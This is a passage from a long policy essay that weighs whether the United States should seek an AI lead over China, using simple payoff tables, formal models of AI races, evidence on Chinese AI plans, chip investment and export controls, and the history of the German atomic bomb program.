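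Officials can easily use the wrong value for *r*. Suppose they see their rival making an enormous effort and put the chance that it is pursuing dominance at 90%. They enter 0.9 into the formula, find that holding back is worth only 18.8, and decide to race. Their estimate may be right for a rival they are already racing, but *r* is the chance that it would contest if they held back. If that chance were only 30%, holding back would be worth 59.6, more than the 48 from racing, and they would have made the wrong choice.

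The threshold depends on the other assumptions. Each of these changes starts from the original example:

| Change | Seeking a lead is worth | Holding back is worth | Seeking a lead is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 80 − 68*r* | *r* > 0.47 |
| Any contest has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe valued at −100 | 33.2 | 80 − 79.2*r* | *r* > 0.59 |
| Early warning lets a democracy that held back win half of all contests | 48 | 80 − 50*r* | *r* > 0.64 |
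| The rival gives up half the time when the democracy seeks a lead, leaving the democracy dominant | 54 | 80 − 68*r* | *r* > 0.38 |
| A world with no dominant state is worth only 40 | 48 | 40 − 28*r* | Always |

The contest could end in catastrophe, which counts against seeking a lead because holding back sometimes avoids the contest. Early warning makes restraint safer, since a democracy that notices the rival's bid in time can still respond. Anyone who expects a strong effort to discourage China can add deterrence to the calculation, which lowers the threshold for seeking a lead, though only slightly in this example.

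When a world with no dominant state is worth only 40, seeking a lead is better at every value of *r*. The democracy would try to dominate even a rival that was certain to leave everyone alone. It doesn't need "they will do it anyway" as a reason, because it prefers its own dominance to a world with no dominant state. That preference may be defensible, since a world of several heavily armed powers could be very dangerous. But it is a preference for hegemony, and someone who holds it can't answer that charge by claiming to choose the lesser evil. For anyone who values a world with no dominant state at least as much as democratic dominance, seeking a lead makes sense only if they think *r* is above 0.25.

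### Models of a large lead

Amodei and others argue that a large lead would calm the race by giving the leader time to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the formal model that most clearly supports this argument.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

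Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is Δ ahead. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of roughly *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level of safety, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70% for a lead of 0.3 and zero for a lead of 1.

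In the model, a large enough lead removes the danger completely, but capability is assigned at random and no team can seek a lead. The model describes what happens when a team has a lead, whereas the United States has to decide whether to pursue one. Doing so might increase enmity between the rivals. If the leader increased its lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, its safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5, making it more likely to cause a disaster.

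Believing the dominance claim would have a similar effect. A country that expects the loser to fall permanently under the winner's control has a much higher *e* than one that expects the loser only to sell less software.

A lead's effect on a rival also depends on whether the rival can see it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extended the earlier model by adding luck, so that the stronger side usually wins but not always. The paper calls a race "decisive" if a small advantage greatly increases the chance of winning, and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut corners to get ahead if they find they are close. On balance, openness is safer than secrecy in this model unless the race is very decisive.

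Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with nuclear weapons. Most countries know they are far behind the nuclear powers and accept a treaty that keeps them there. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States mistakenly thought it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles and rushed to build them. The current American lead in AI is probably too small, and too hard to measure, to discourage a race.

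The effect of a lead also depends on how much the laggard minds losing. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable avoids risky technology while it is behind. A laggard that is both capable and very hostile takes the risk, and the danger to everyone falls if it catches up. China is certainly a capable laggard, so on this model a moderate American lead is reassuring only if the two countries are not too hostile to each other.

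*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race or pause, where a catastrophe can be worse than losing the race. Racing makes a state faster, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A bigger lead makes the leader more willing to pause, because it can probably win anyway, but makes the laggard less willing, because cutting corners may be its only chance of winning.

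The overall effect depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. The table below applies the paper's formulas to two states that place no value on losing and are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. In the last column, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Badness of catastrophe (a safe victory is worth 1) | Evenly matched | One side well ahead |
|---|---|---|
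| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2.5 | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race | Both pause |

If a catastrophe is 5 times as bad as victory is good, a large lead helps a lot, because the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard then prefers to pause too, so neither needs to trust the other. If a catastrophe is only 2.5 times as bad, the lead removes the chance of a mutual pause, because the laggard takes advantage of the leader's caution. The argument that a lead calms a rival therefore works best when the rival is already very frightened of losing control of AI, but advocates of an American lead usually describe China as unworried about that.

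In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state eventually wins even if both pause. Armstrong and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues also assume an eventual winner. Because all three models make this assumption, they can show how dangerous such a race would be, but they can't test the no-alternative claim.

A leader might also be able to persuade the laggard to hold back by offering it something. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it. This resembles Aschenbrenner's offer to share the peaceful benefits of AI. But when the rewards of being first are high, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

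### A lead that invites an attack

In these models, laggards can race or be careful, but they can't attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country close to a decisive military advantage would be in serious danger of war unless its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, didn't know how close the leader was, or thought they could still win.

None of these helps the leader much. If China doesn't understand what superintelligence could do, it isn't racing to build it, and the United States loses its main reason to race. A project on that scale would be very hard to keep secret. And if China thinks it can still win, the race must be close, so the United States doesn't have the spare time that a large lead was supposed to provide.

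This seems to contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues, who argue that a laggard gives up when it can see that the leader is far ahead. Both can be right, because a laggard that expects defeat to be bearable will probably accept it, while one that expects to be at the winner's mercy has reason to do something desperate. So a lead is more likely to calm a rival if it stops well short of dominance, or if the leader can convincingly promise not to use it to dominate. Officials who talk about "unchallenged" dominance make such a promise harder to believe.

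Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power starting a war over data centers that seem to be doing nothing harmful. But they think an attack would become much more likely if one country's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. An American lead would be growing fastest at that same point.

### Could going faster be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in her chapter of a collection she produced with colleagues, that moving faster could make the world more stable, provided that countries can see what their rivals are doing. Most people who worry about the security dilemma want governments to slow down.

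Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals have built, what they intend and what they would fight over. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If uncertainty causes the danger, it makes sense to get through this period quickly. Once it arrives, AGI could help governments avoid misunderstandings, for example by predicting how a rival would interpret a blockade or where sanctions might lead.

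The argument assumes that governments can observe one another's test results and computing power, though not their code, and that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Kreps admits that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress could lose out to one that doesn't, and China might prefer to hide its progress. She also accepts that an AI's mistakes could lead a government that trusted it into a crisis.

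This argument depends mostly on openness, which a country trying to win has good reasons to avoid. Speed without openness would leave everyone less time to discover what was going on. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that competition is already making companies less careful. They used to hold some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow the companies to relax their safeguards if competitors do.

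Brundage also predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the uncertain period is already short, and shortening it further would gain little.

Openness would not necessarily make the race safer either. If Washington and Beijing could see each other's progress clearly, they might discover that they were only a few months apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning implies that this discovery would make the race more dangerous if a small lead was likely to settle it, and safer if it wasn't. Kreps wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon, but they are unlikely to do so while they believe that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else.

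## Would China pursue dominance if the United States held back?

The case for seeking a lead depends heavily on how likely China would be to pursue dominance even if the United States held back. Nobody can measure that likelihood directly, but the order of events gives some evidence. If China made its biggest plans before the United States did anything to provoke it, American restraint probably wouldn't make China drop them, though it might if China made them afterward.

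China might want a world-leading AI industry, superintelligence, or dominance over other countries. Evidence that it wants the first isn't evidence that it wants the others.

### What came first

| Date | Chinese moves | American moves and technical events |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Starts a state chip fund and publishes Made in China 2025 | Refuses Intel permission to supply chips for a Chinese supercomputer |
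| 2016 | | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go; the White House publishes reports on AI |
| July 2017 | Publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | |
| 2018–2020 | Adds money to the chip fund | Restricts sales to ZTE and Huawei |
| October 2022 | | Restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to all of China |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Trump orders policies to enhance American AI dominance |
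| August 2025 | Publishes detailed guidance for the AI+ Initiative | |
| March 2026 | Adopts the 15th Five-Year Plan | |
| September 2026 | Agrees with Washington on an AI incident channel | Agrees with Beijing on the same channel |

China wanted to make its own chips long before the 2022 US export controls. Its government set up a chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published the following May, set a target that by 2025 Chinese firms would supply 70% of the core components and materials used in the country's factories.

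But American restrictions on Chinese computing also predate the 2022 controls. In early 2015 the US government stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, because it suspected that China used such machines for nuclear weapons research. By then, Chinese planners had a reason to worry about depending on American chips.

China's interest in AI grew quickly after March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo, and no American official had used it to seek a lead over China. If an impressive program was enough to make China try harder, restraint by the American government wouldn't prevent that unless American companies also stopped building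 such programs.

In October 2016 the Obama White House published reports on AI that recommended more research money, more trained workers and attention to safety. China's plan of July 2017 covered many of the same topics, so Chinese officials may have been copying a policy they admired more than responding to a threat.

The State Council, China's cabinet, described AI in that plan as a new focus of international competition and noted that the major developed countries were building national strategies around it. The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan.

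China's 2017 AI plan is good evidence that China would try to lead in AI even without export controls to provoke it, since the plan came five years before the broad controls of 2022. It is weak evidence about whether China would pursue dominance, because it was mostly about industry, research, public services and defense, and few people in any government then expected superintelligence soon.

### The case that China is not racing to superintelligence

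China's later plans put even more weight on everyday uses. Premier Li Qiang announced the AI+ Initiative in 2024, and the State Council issued detailed guidance in August 2025. According to Meta-Guide's *China’s Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition*, the guidance set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China is supposed to have an "intelligent economy" by 2035.

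Transformer points out that the AI+ guidance does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the state newspaper *People's Daily*, China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country benefits from these technologies by using them widely, which Jeffrey Ding thinks is true of most inventions. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that officials want uses of AI that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy.

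Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made the same case to a House committee in April 2026. In his testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), he said that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI. They want AI to speed up manufacturing, health care, drug discovery and other sectors, and they especially emphasize robots, where China's factories give it an advantage.

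China's AI+ guidance is some evidence of what Beijing wants, because local officials across China use it to decide what to fund. If Beijing secretly cared most about superintelligence, it would be sending its own bureaucracy in the wrong direction. Governments don't usually publish their secret weapons programs, so the guidance can't rule out a secret project, but it does suggest that most of the government's effort goes elsewhere.

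The money points the same way. Chan and Transformer give these figures:

| Spending or investment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's planned AI investment over three years | More than $53 billion |
| Microsoft's AI capital spending in 2025 | About $80 billion |
| Planned spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 | $650 billion |
| Money raised by Zhipu, a leading Chinese lab | About $2 billion |
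| Microsoft's investment in OpenAI | $13 billion |

Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, while the four American companies plan to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026. Analysts at BMI, part of the ratings company Fitch, estimate that private AI investment is about 23 times as high in the United States as in mainland China, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Resolve in the AI Race* (2026).

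Private investment figures leave out much of what China spends, because the state supplies a lot of the money. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how state-backed funds have reshaped the country's technology investment. Chan mentions a new national venture capital fund of $138 billion, with robotics among its main targets. But even if China spent the whole fund on AI in one year, that would be about a fifth of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026.

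Low spending doesn't show that China lacks ambition, however. Chan attributes Chinese labs' smaller budgets partly to a shortage of capital and partly to American export controls. Neither supporters of those controls nor critics of the race can treat low spending as proof that China isn't trying, because they don't know what Chinese labs would spend if Nvidia could sell them as many chips as they wanted.

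China's failure to pool its chips is better evidence. A government in a hurry to build superintelligence could give all its scarce chips to its best lab without needing more. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to do this. China's chips remain spread among competing companies, many of which use them to serve customers.

That evidence has limits too. The American government hasn't pooled its country's chips either, yet most people who talk about a race think the United States is in one. American companies are the ones racing, and they can afford huge clusters of their own. So the answer depends not only on the Chinese state's plans but also on what Chinese labs want and what the army might do with their work.

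### The case that it is, or soon will be

According to Transformer, the heads of several leading Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said openly that they want to build AGI. In January 2026, Zhipu and Tsinghua University hosted a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. The speakers included Zhipu's founder, Moonshot's chief executive, and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

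By November some Chinese companies were also talking about AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but haven't accepted the idea of superintelligence. If so, they don't yet expect the kind of AI that might let one country dominate the rest.

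The government's language has changed too, although people disagree about how much. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, officials promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer calls this wording cautious and notes that the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which sounds much less dramatic. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* replies that this reading made sense for the 2017 plan but is hard to sustain now, because the new plan treats AGI and general-purpose large models as separate tracks.

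ChinaTalk seems to be right about what officials meant by AGI, since they wouldn't have needed to list it separately if they had meant ordinary chatbots. But Transformer is right that a promise to explore development paths is a fairly small commitment. A government staking its future on AGI would probably set a deadline and a budget for it, as the State Council set adoption targets for AI+.

An article in The Wire China argues that Beijing's focus on economic growth doesn't show that China is "not AGI-pilled", meaning not convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. The Wire China also published Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's case that China isn't racing.

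The distinction between using AI and building AGI may also be weaker in China than in America. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-supported AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will be enough to reach AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world. On that view, factory robots are useful to the economy and might also be a step toward AGI.

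In Wuhan, adopting AI is partly a means to AGI, although critics of the race often cite adoption as evidence that China has a different goal. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study from a Georgetown University research center, describes a plan to connect AI to activity across the city. The system's developers expect data from real life to help bring about AGI, and they expect the system to improve itself as people use it.

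The Chinese army's interest in AI is clearer. Anthropic reports that Chinese military strategists hope to use AI to catch up with and eventually surpass the American armed forces. The army already buys commercial systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against export controls, argues that China's leading AI companies are civilian and have few or no military links.

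Both accounts could be true, because a military can use a civilian company's model without running the company, particularly if anyone can download the model. But the militaries of all great powers want drone swarms, and that doesn't imply a plan for superintelligence. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that in May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with eight American technology companies to put their AI on its classified networks. If buying AI for the military showed that a country wanted dominance, these agreements would show that the United States wants it too.

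Chinese labs' statements are the best evidence that parts of China would pursue AGI for their own reasons. Many of the labs' researchers find the problem exciting and would probably want to solve it whatever Washington did. But American labs showed them which methods work and made the goal seem attainable, so an American slowdown might change how quickly they pursue it. None of this shows that Xi Jinping wants to use AGI to dominate the world, or that he has decided to build it no matter what.

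Official opinion could change quickly. In September 2026 Beijing dismissed American warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Two months later, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory, warned that AI might develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, although the article didn't call for slowing down.

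If a Chinese leader came to believe *Qiushi*'s warning, he might become more cautious. He might also conclude that AI is much more powerful than he had thought, and that China must not let the Americans have it first. Many Americans have drawn the same conclusion about China from similar warnings.

### Did export controls make China try harder?

Export controls are the part of American lead-seeking that most plainly targets China, so they are the best place to look for a response.

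Anthropic argues that China's drive to make its own chips began before the American restrictions, and that despite Beijing's spending, Chinese companies still can't make enough good ones. It cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that access to restricted American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference, and who dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's efforts to make its own.

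Chan agrees that the drive is old. Two of China's largest chipmakers are Hua Hong, which dates from the 1990s, and SMIC, which dates from 2000. In 2014 the government set a goal of leading in every major part of the industry by 2030. But Chan thinks American policy greatly intensified the effort. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its best chips, and kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China. The Biden administration followed with the broad controls of 2022 and 2023. Chan told the House committee that these measures "sent shockwaves through China's party-state system".

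He gives several examples of what followed:

- In 2025 Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of the AI chips sold in China. Before 2023 Nvidia alone had at least 90% of that market.
- Huawei plans to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000.
- Chinese chip factories aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years.
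- A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the kind of lithography machine that China can't buy, although it probably won't be ready for commercial use for years.
- In the latest five-year plan, officials call for "extraordinary measures" to get around the controls, especially in chips.

Anthropic and Chan disagree less than they appear to, because they are mostly answering different questions. Anthropic thinks China won't succeed in making chips as good as America's in the quantities it needs, while Chan thinks China is trying harder to do so. Restrictions can lead China to try harder even if it never succeeds.

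The independence claim is about what a rival will try to do, so China's effort matters more to it. China's old chip programs show that it would have wanted its own chips even if there had been no controls, but not that it would have wanted them as much as it does now.

The rise in Chinese chipmakers' market share is weaker evidence of effort than it looks, because export controls can raise that share even if the chipmakers do nothing new. Suppose Chinese companies bought 100 AI chips a year, 90 from Nvidia and 10 from Chinese makers. If controls removed 75 of Nvidia's chips and the Chinese makers still sold 10, they would supply 10 of the remaining 25, and their share would rise from 10% to 40%. Chinese output has grown, but market share doesn't show how much of that growth the controls caused.

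The chip fund gives a rougher but more direct measure of effort:

| Year | Money raised | Change from the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About 139 billion yuan | |
| 2019 | About 204 billion yuan | Up 47% |
| 2024 | About 344 billion yuan | Up 69% |

The 2019 round came soon after the American measures against ZTE and Huawei, and the 2024 round came after the broad controls. This timing fits Chan's account, but three figures aren't enough to separate the effect of American policy from the effects of a growing economy, China's existing ambitions and worldwide excitement about AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

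A good study would need a comparison. Researchers could measure how much Chinese investment changed after the 2022 controls for chip products that the United States restricted, such as advanced chips and the tools for making them, and for products it left alone, such as the simple chips in washing machines. If investment rose by 80% for restricted products and 30% for the others, the extra 50 percentage points would be an estimate of the controls' effect.

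Even that estimate would probably be too low. Chan says the controls made Beijing seek self-sufficiency across the whole chip industry, including in products it could still import, because it feared losing those next. So some of the 30% increase might also be a response to the controls.

A loosening of the controls offers another test. In April 2025 the United States banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but in July it said sales could resume. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about suspected security flaws in the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. This suggests that China's chip drive is not simply a reaction to current American restrictions.

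This could mean that China wanted self-sufficiency all along, as Anthropic maintains. But it could also mean that Beijing learned from the controls not to depend on the United States, and removing them may not reverse that. In that case, American restraint would have changed China's behavior more in 2018 than it would now.

A country may want a secure supply of chips only to keep its factories and data centers running, so it would be a stretch to call any of this a bid for dominance. But the chip drive could make a later bid easier. Chan expects the controls to slow China's AI in the near term and perhaps speed up its chipmaking in the longer term. In that case, the United States would have gained time but also given China a stronger reason to build the chipmaking capacity it lacks.

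### How people in China responded to Amodei

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for both a slower American AI industry and tighter limits on China. Chinese officials and state media responded almost entirely to the limits. An editorial in the state-backed newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The newspaper accused Amodei of trying to curb China's development and shut it out of global AI governance, and argued that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely.

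As Stan observed, the commerce ministry treated a private executive's essay as if it were White House policy. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, gave *Global Times* a reason for doing so. Once people describe AI as a technology that will decide national security and the future of civilization, Liu said, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

State media would probably have attacked any American proposal for tighter controls, so these responses can't show that the essay changed Chinese policy. Anthropic makes a similar point about Chinese officials who call the controls futile, who may be trying to influence Washington. But the responses do show how little credit a country gets for restraint when it also tries to hold its rival back. This episode can't show how China responds to American restraint, because Beijing didn't think the United States was exercising any.

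Some Chinese scholars also accept a version of the inevitability premise. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that leading labs in several countries slow down or pause together, if each could check that the others were doing so. Researchers at Fudan University doubted this would happen, partly because "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". They also suspected Anthropic's motives, since it was preparing to go public, and noted reports that it had sent engineers to help an American intelligence agency design cyberattacks.

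If Chinese leaders agree with the Fudan researchers, they will expect the United States to race no matter what China does, just as many Americans expect of China. The two countries would then race even in an assurance game, where each would prefer to hold back if the other did.

### A DeepSeek researcher's reasons for racing

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, gave a more personal answer in a blog post on September 13, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He writes kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out an AI model's calculations. Zhang (2026) translates parts of the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu predicts that within six months to a year AI will write kernels as well as he does, and he is sad about this because he loves the work.

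Liu explains that if he slacked off or held up DeepSeek's training, "other companies' models would develop all the same" and end his career anyway. So he writes, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." American companies reason the same way about China. Liu doesn't complain about export controls here or say which country the other companies are in. He would have the same competitive reason to keep working if all of them were Chinese.

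Liu then gives a different reason, about who might win. He fears a future in which a few companies own the best AI and everyone else has to use feeble versions. He says he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compares that prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He prefers DeepSeek because it gives its models away, so that everyone can have powerful AI cheaply.

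The comparison with Hitler is grotesque, as Zhang says, but its logic is very close to that of Aschenbrenner's warning about authoritarian superintelligence. Each man thinks that powerful AI is coming whatever he does, fears the people on the other side, and would not be reassured to hear that they mean well. Each concludes that his own side must keep up.

Unlike the strongest American advocates of a lead, Liu rejects the idea that someone must dominate advanced AI. He wants everybody to have it, and doesn't say that DeepSeek or China should control it instead of Anthropic. His plan carries serious dangers of its own, because it would give powerful AI to criminals and terrorists too, but it isn't a plan for Chinese hegemony.

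Liu's post fits two incompatible accounts of China's behavior. When he writes about his career, he sounds like someone who would race whatever the Americans did, but his comments on Anthropic show that fear of an American company's power gives him another reason to race. The American pursuit of a lead seems to have strengthened a motive he already had. Liu is one engineer, though, and he doesn't decide how much China spends on AI.

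His readers' reactions suggest that many people in Chinese technology share his view. Zhang reports that *Huxiu*, *36Kr* and the state-owned *Yicai* covered the post sympathetically, and that comments on it were overwhelmingly supportive, with some calling Anthropic "techno-fascist". As of September 18, DeepSeek hadn't endorsed the post or asked Liu to remove it. The comments came from the sort of people who would have to build a Chinese superintelligence, though they aren't a survey and censors may have deleted others.

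Zhang thinks this hostility is fairly new. Chinese technologists used to believe that they shared ideals and commercial interests with their American colleagues. At a conference in Seoul that summer, Zhang explained Amodei's views to a Chinese man, who was baffled that anyone would reason so simply from a belief in democracy to a policy of export controls. Political analysts in Beijing are more inclined to look for a hidden plan against China. Zhang thinks they underestimate how sincere the Americans are and how much Americans disagree with one another.

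This is the security dilemma on a small scale. Even if Amodei sincerely wants to protect democracy, Chinese engineers can take his essay as proof that Americans want to hold them back.

### An incident channel in the middle of the argument

Less than two weeks after the *Global Times* editorial, Trump and Xi met in Washington, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also established a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

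Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought such steps could keep problems from escalating. The two governments also agreed to work on crisis communication between their armed forces. After meeting Xi again on November 19, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting gives few details. On November 24, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column on what the AI dialogue should cover next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month.

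The agreement is evidence against the most extreme view of China, that Beijing refuses to discuss the dangers of AI at all, but it is compatible with almost every other view. The channel doesn't limit what either country builds, so a government determined to win could accept it while giving up very little. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades.

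### Why the evidence stops short of an answer

The United States has never held back in AI, so nobody has seen what China would do if it did. Before 2018 Washington made much less effort to slow China down, but American companies were still ahead and moving quickly. Since then Washington has tightened controls, sometimes loosened them, and called for dominance throughout.

"Holding back" could also mean lifting chip controls, slowing American labs or giving up the goal of dominance. If the United States lifted the controls, Chinese leaders might feel less threatened, but their labs would have more chips to race with. If it slowed its labs and kept the controls, China would have less to copy and might still feel contained. We couldn't infer much about China's response to one of these policies from its response to another.

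China would very probably try to build a leading AI industry whatever the United States did, since China announced that goal before most of the US pressure began. Some Chinese labs would probably pursue AGI too, because their founders want it and because they compete with one another. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state would make an all-out attempt to build superintelligence, and even less that it would use AI to seek dominance over the United States if the United States weren't seeking dominance itself.

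Being 95% sure that China wants to lead in AI doesn't justify being 95% sure that it would seek dominance if the United States held back. But it would also be a mistake to put that chance near zero because the AI+ guidance doesn't mention AGI. China's leaders could change their minds, and the country's labs, chip industry and military interest in AI would help them pursue dominance if they did.

A real American slowdown would provide better evidence. If Congress passed a law like the one Amodei proposed in November, researchers could compare whether Beijing spent more on the largest training projects after the law than before it, and whether it began to move scarce chips from ordinary businesses to a single lab. The pace at which Chinese labs release new models would be less useful evidence, because those labs might slow down simply from having fewer American advances to copy.

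## What past arms races show about "if we don't, they will"

Outsiders can't read the Chinese government's files on AI, but historians can read much of what Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union wrote about their weapons, because Germany lost its war and the Soviet Union collapsed. For several arms races, historians can therefore compare what American leaders expected a rival to do with what the rival did. The leaders were sometimes badly wrong, overestimating the rival in some cases and underestimating it in others.

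### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, and it soon occupied Czechoslovakia, which had a uranium mine. As Wellerstein explained in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* (2015), fear of a Nazi atomic bomb first drove both the American and the British efforts to build one. Several of the scientists who pressed for those efforts were Jewish refugees from Europe who had good reason to be afraid.

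In October 1941 Franklin Roosevelt told his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, to explore building an atomic bomb. The work grew into the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak.

The Germans were doing almost nothing comparable. In 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg what he would need to build a bomb. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious, according to the historian David Holloway in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). By the end of that year the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never built an industrial program, according to the museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. Holloway cites an estimate that about 1,000 people worked on the German project in all.

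The Allies did not learn the state of Germany's bomb program until November 1944, when the Alsos Mission, a team they had sent to investigate German science, reached Strasbourg. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read captured papers there and was relieved to find that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb (Big Think). Preston (2017) blames the Allies' overestimate of the German program on scraps of intelligence combined with fear of the worst case.

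The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because he no longer feared that Germany would build one. Nearly everyone else on the American project kept working, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945.

The German case fits only half of the independence claim. German decisions didn't depend on American ones. The Germans knew so little about the Manhattan Project that Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. But Germany wasn't pursuing a bomb on any serious scale.

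Roosevelt's decision was still defensible, because even a 10% chance of Hitler getting an atomic bomb first would have justified a great deal of effort. But this history suggests that he should have tried harder, and earlier, to find out whether the danger was real. The Alsos Mission began only in late 1943, about a year after the Germans had given up on an industrial program.

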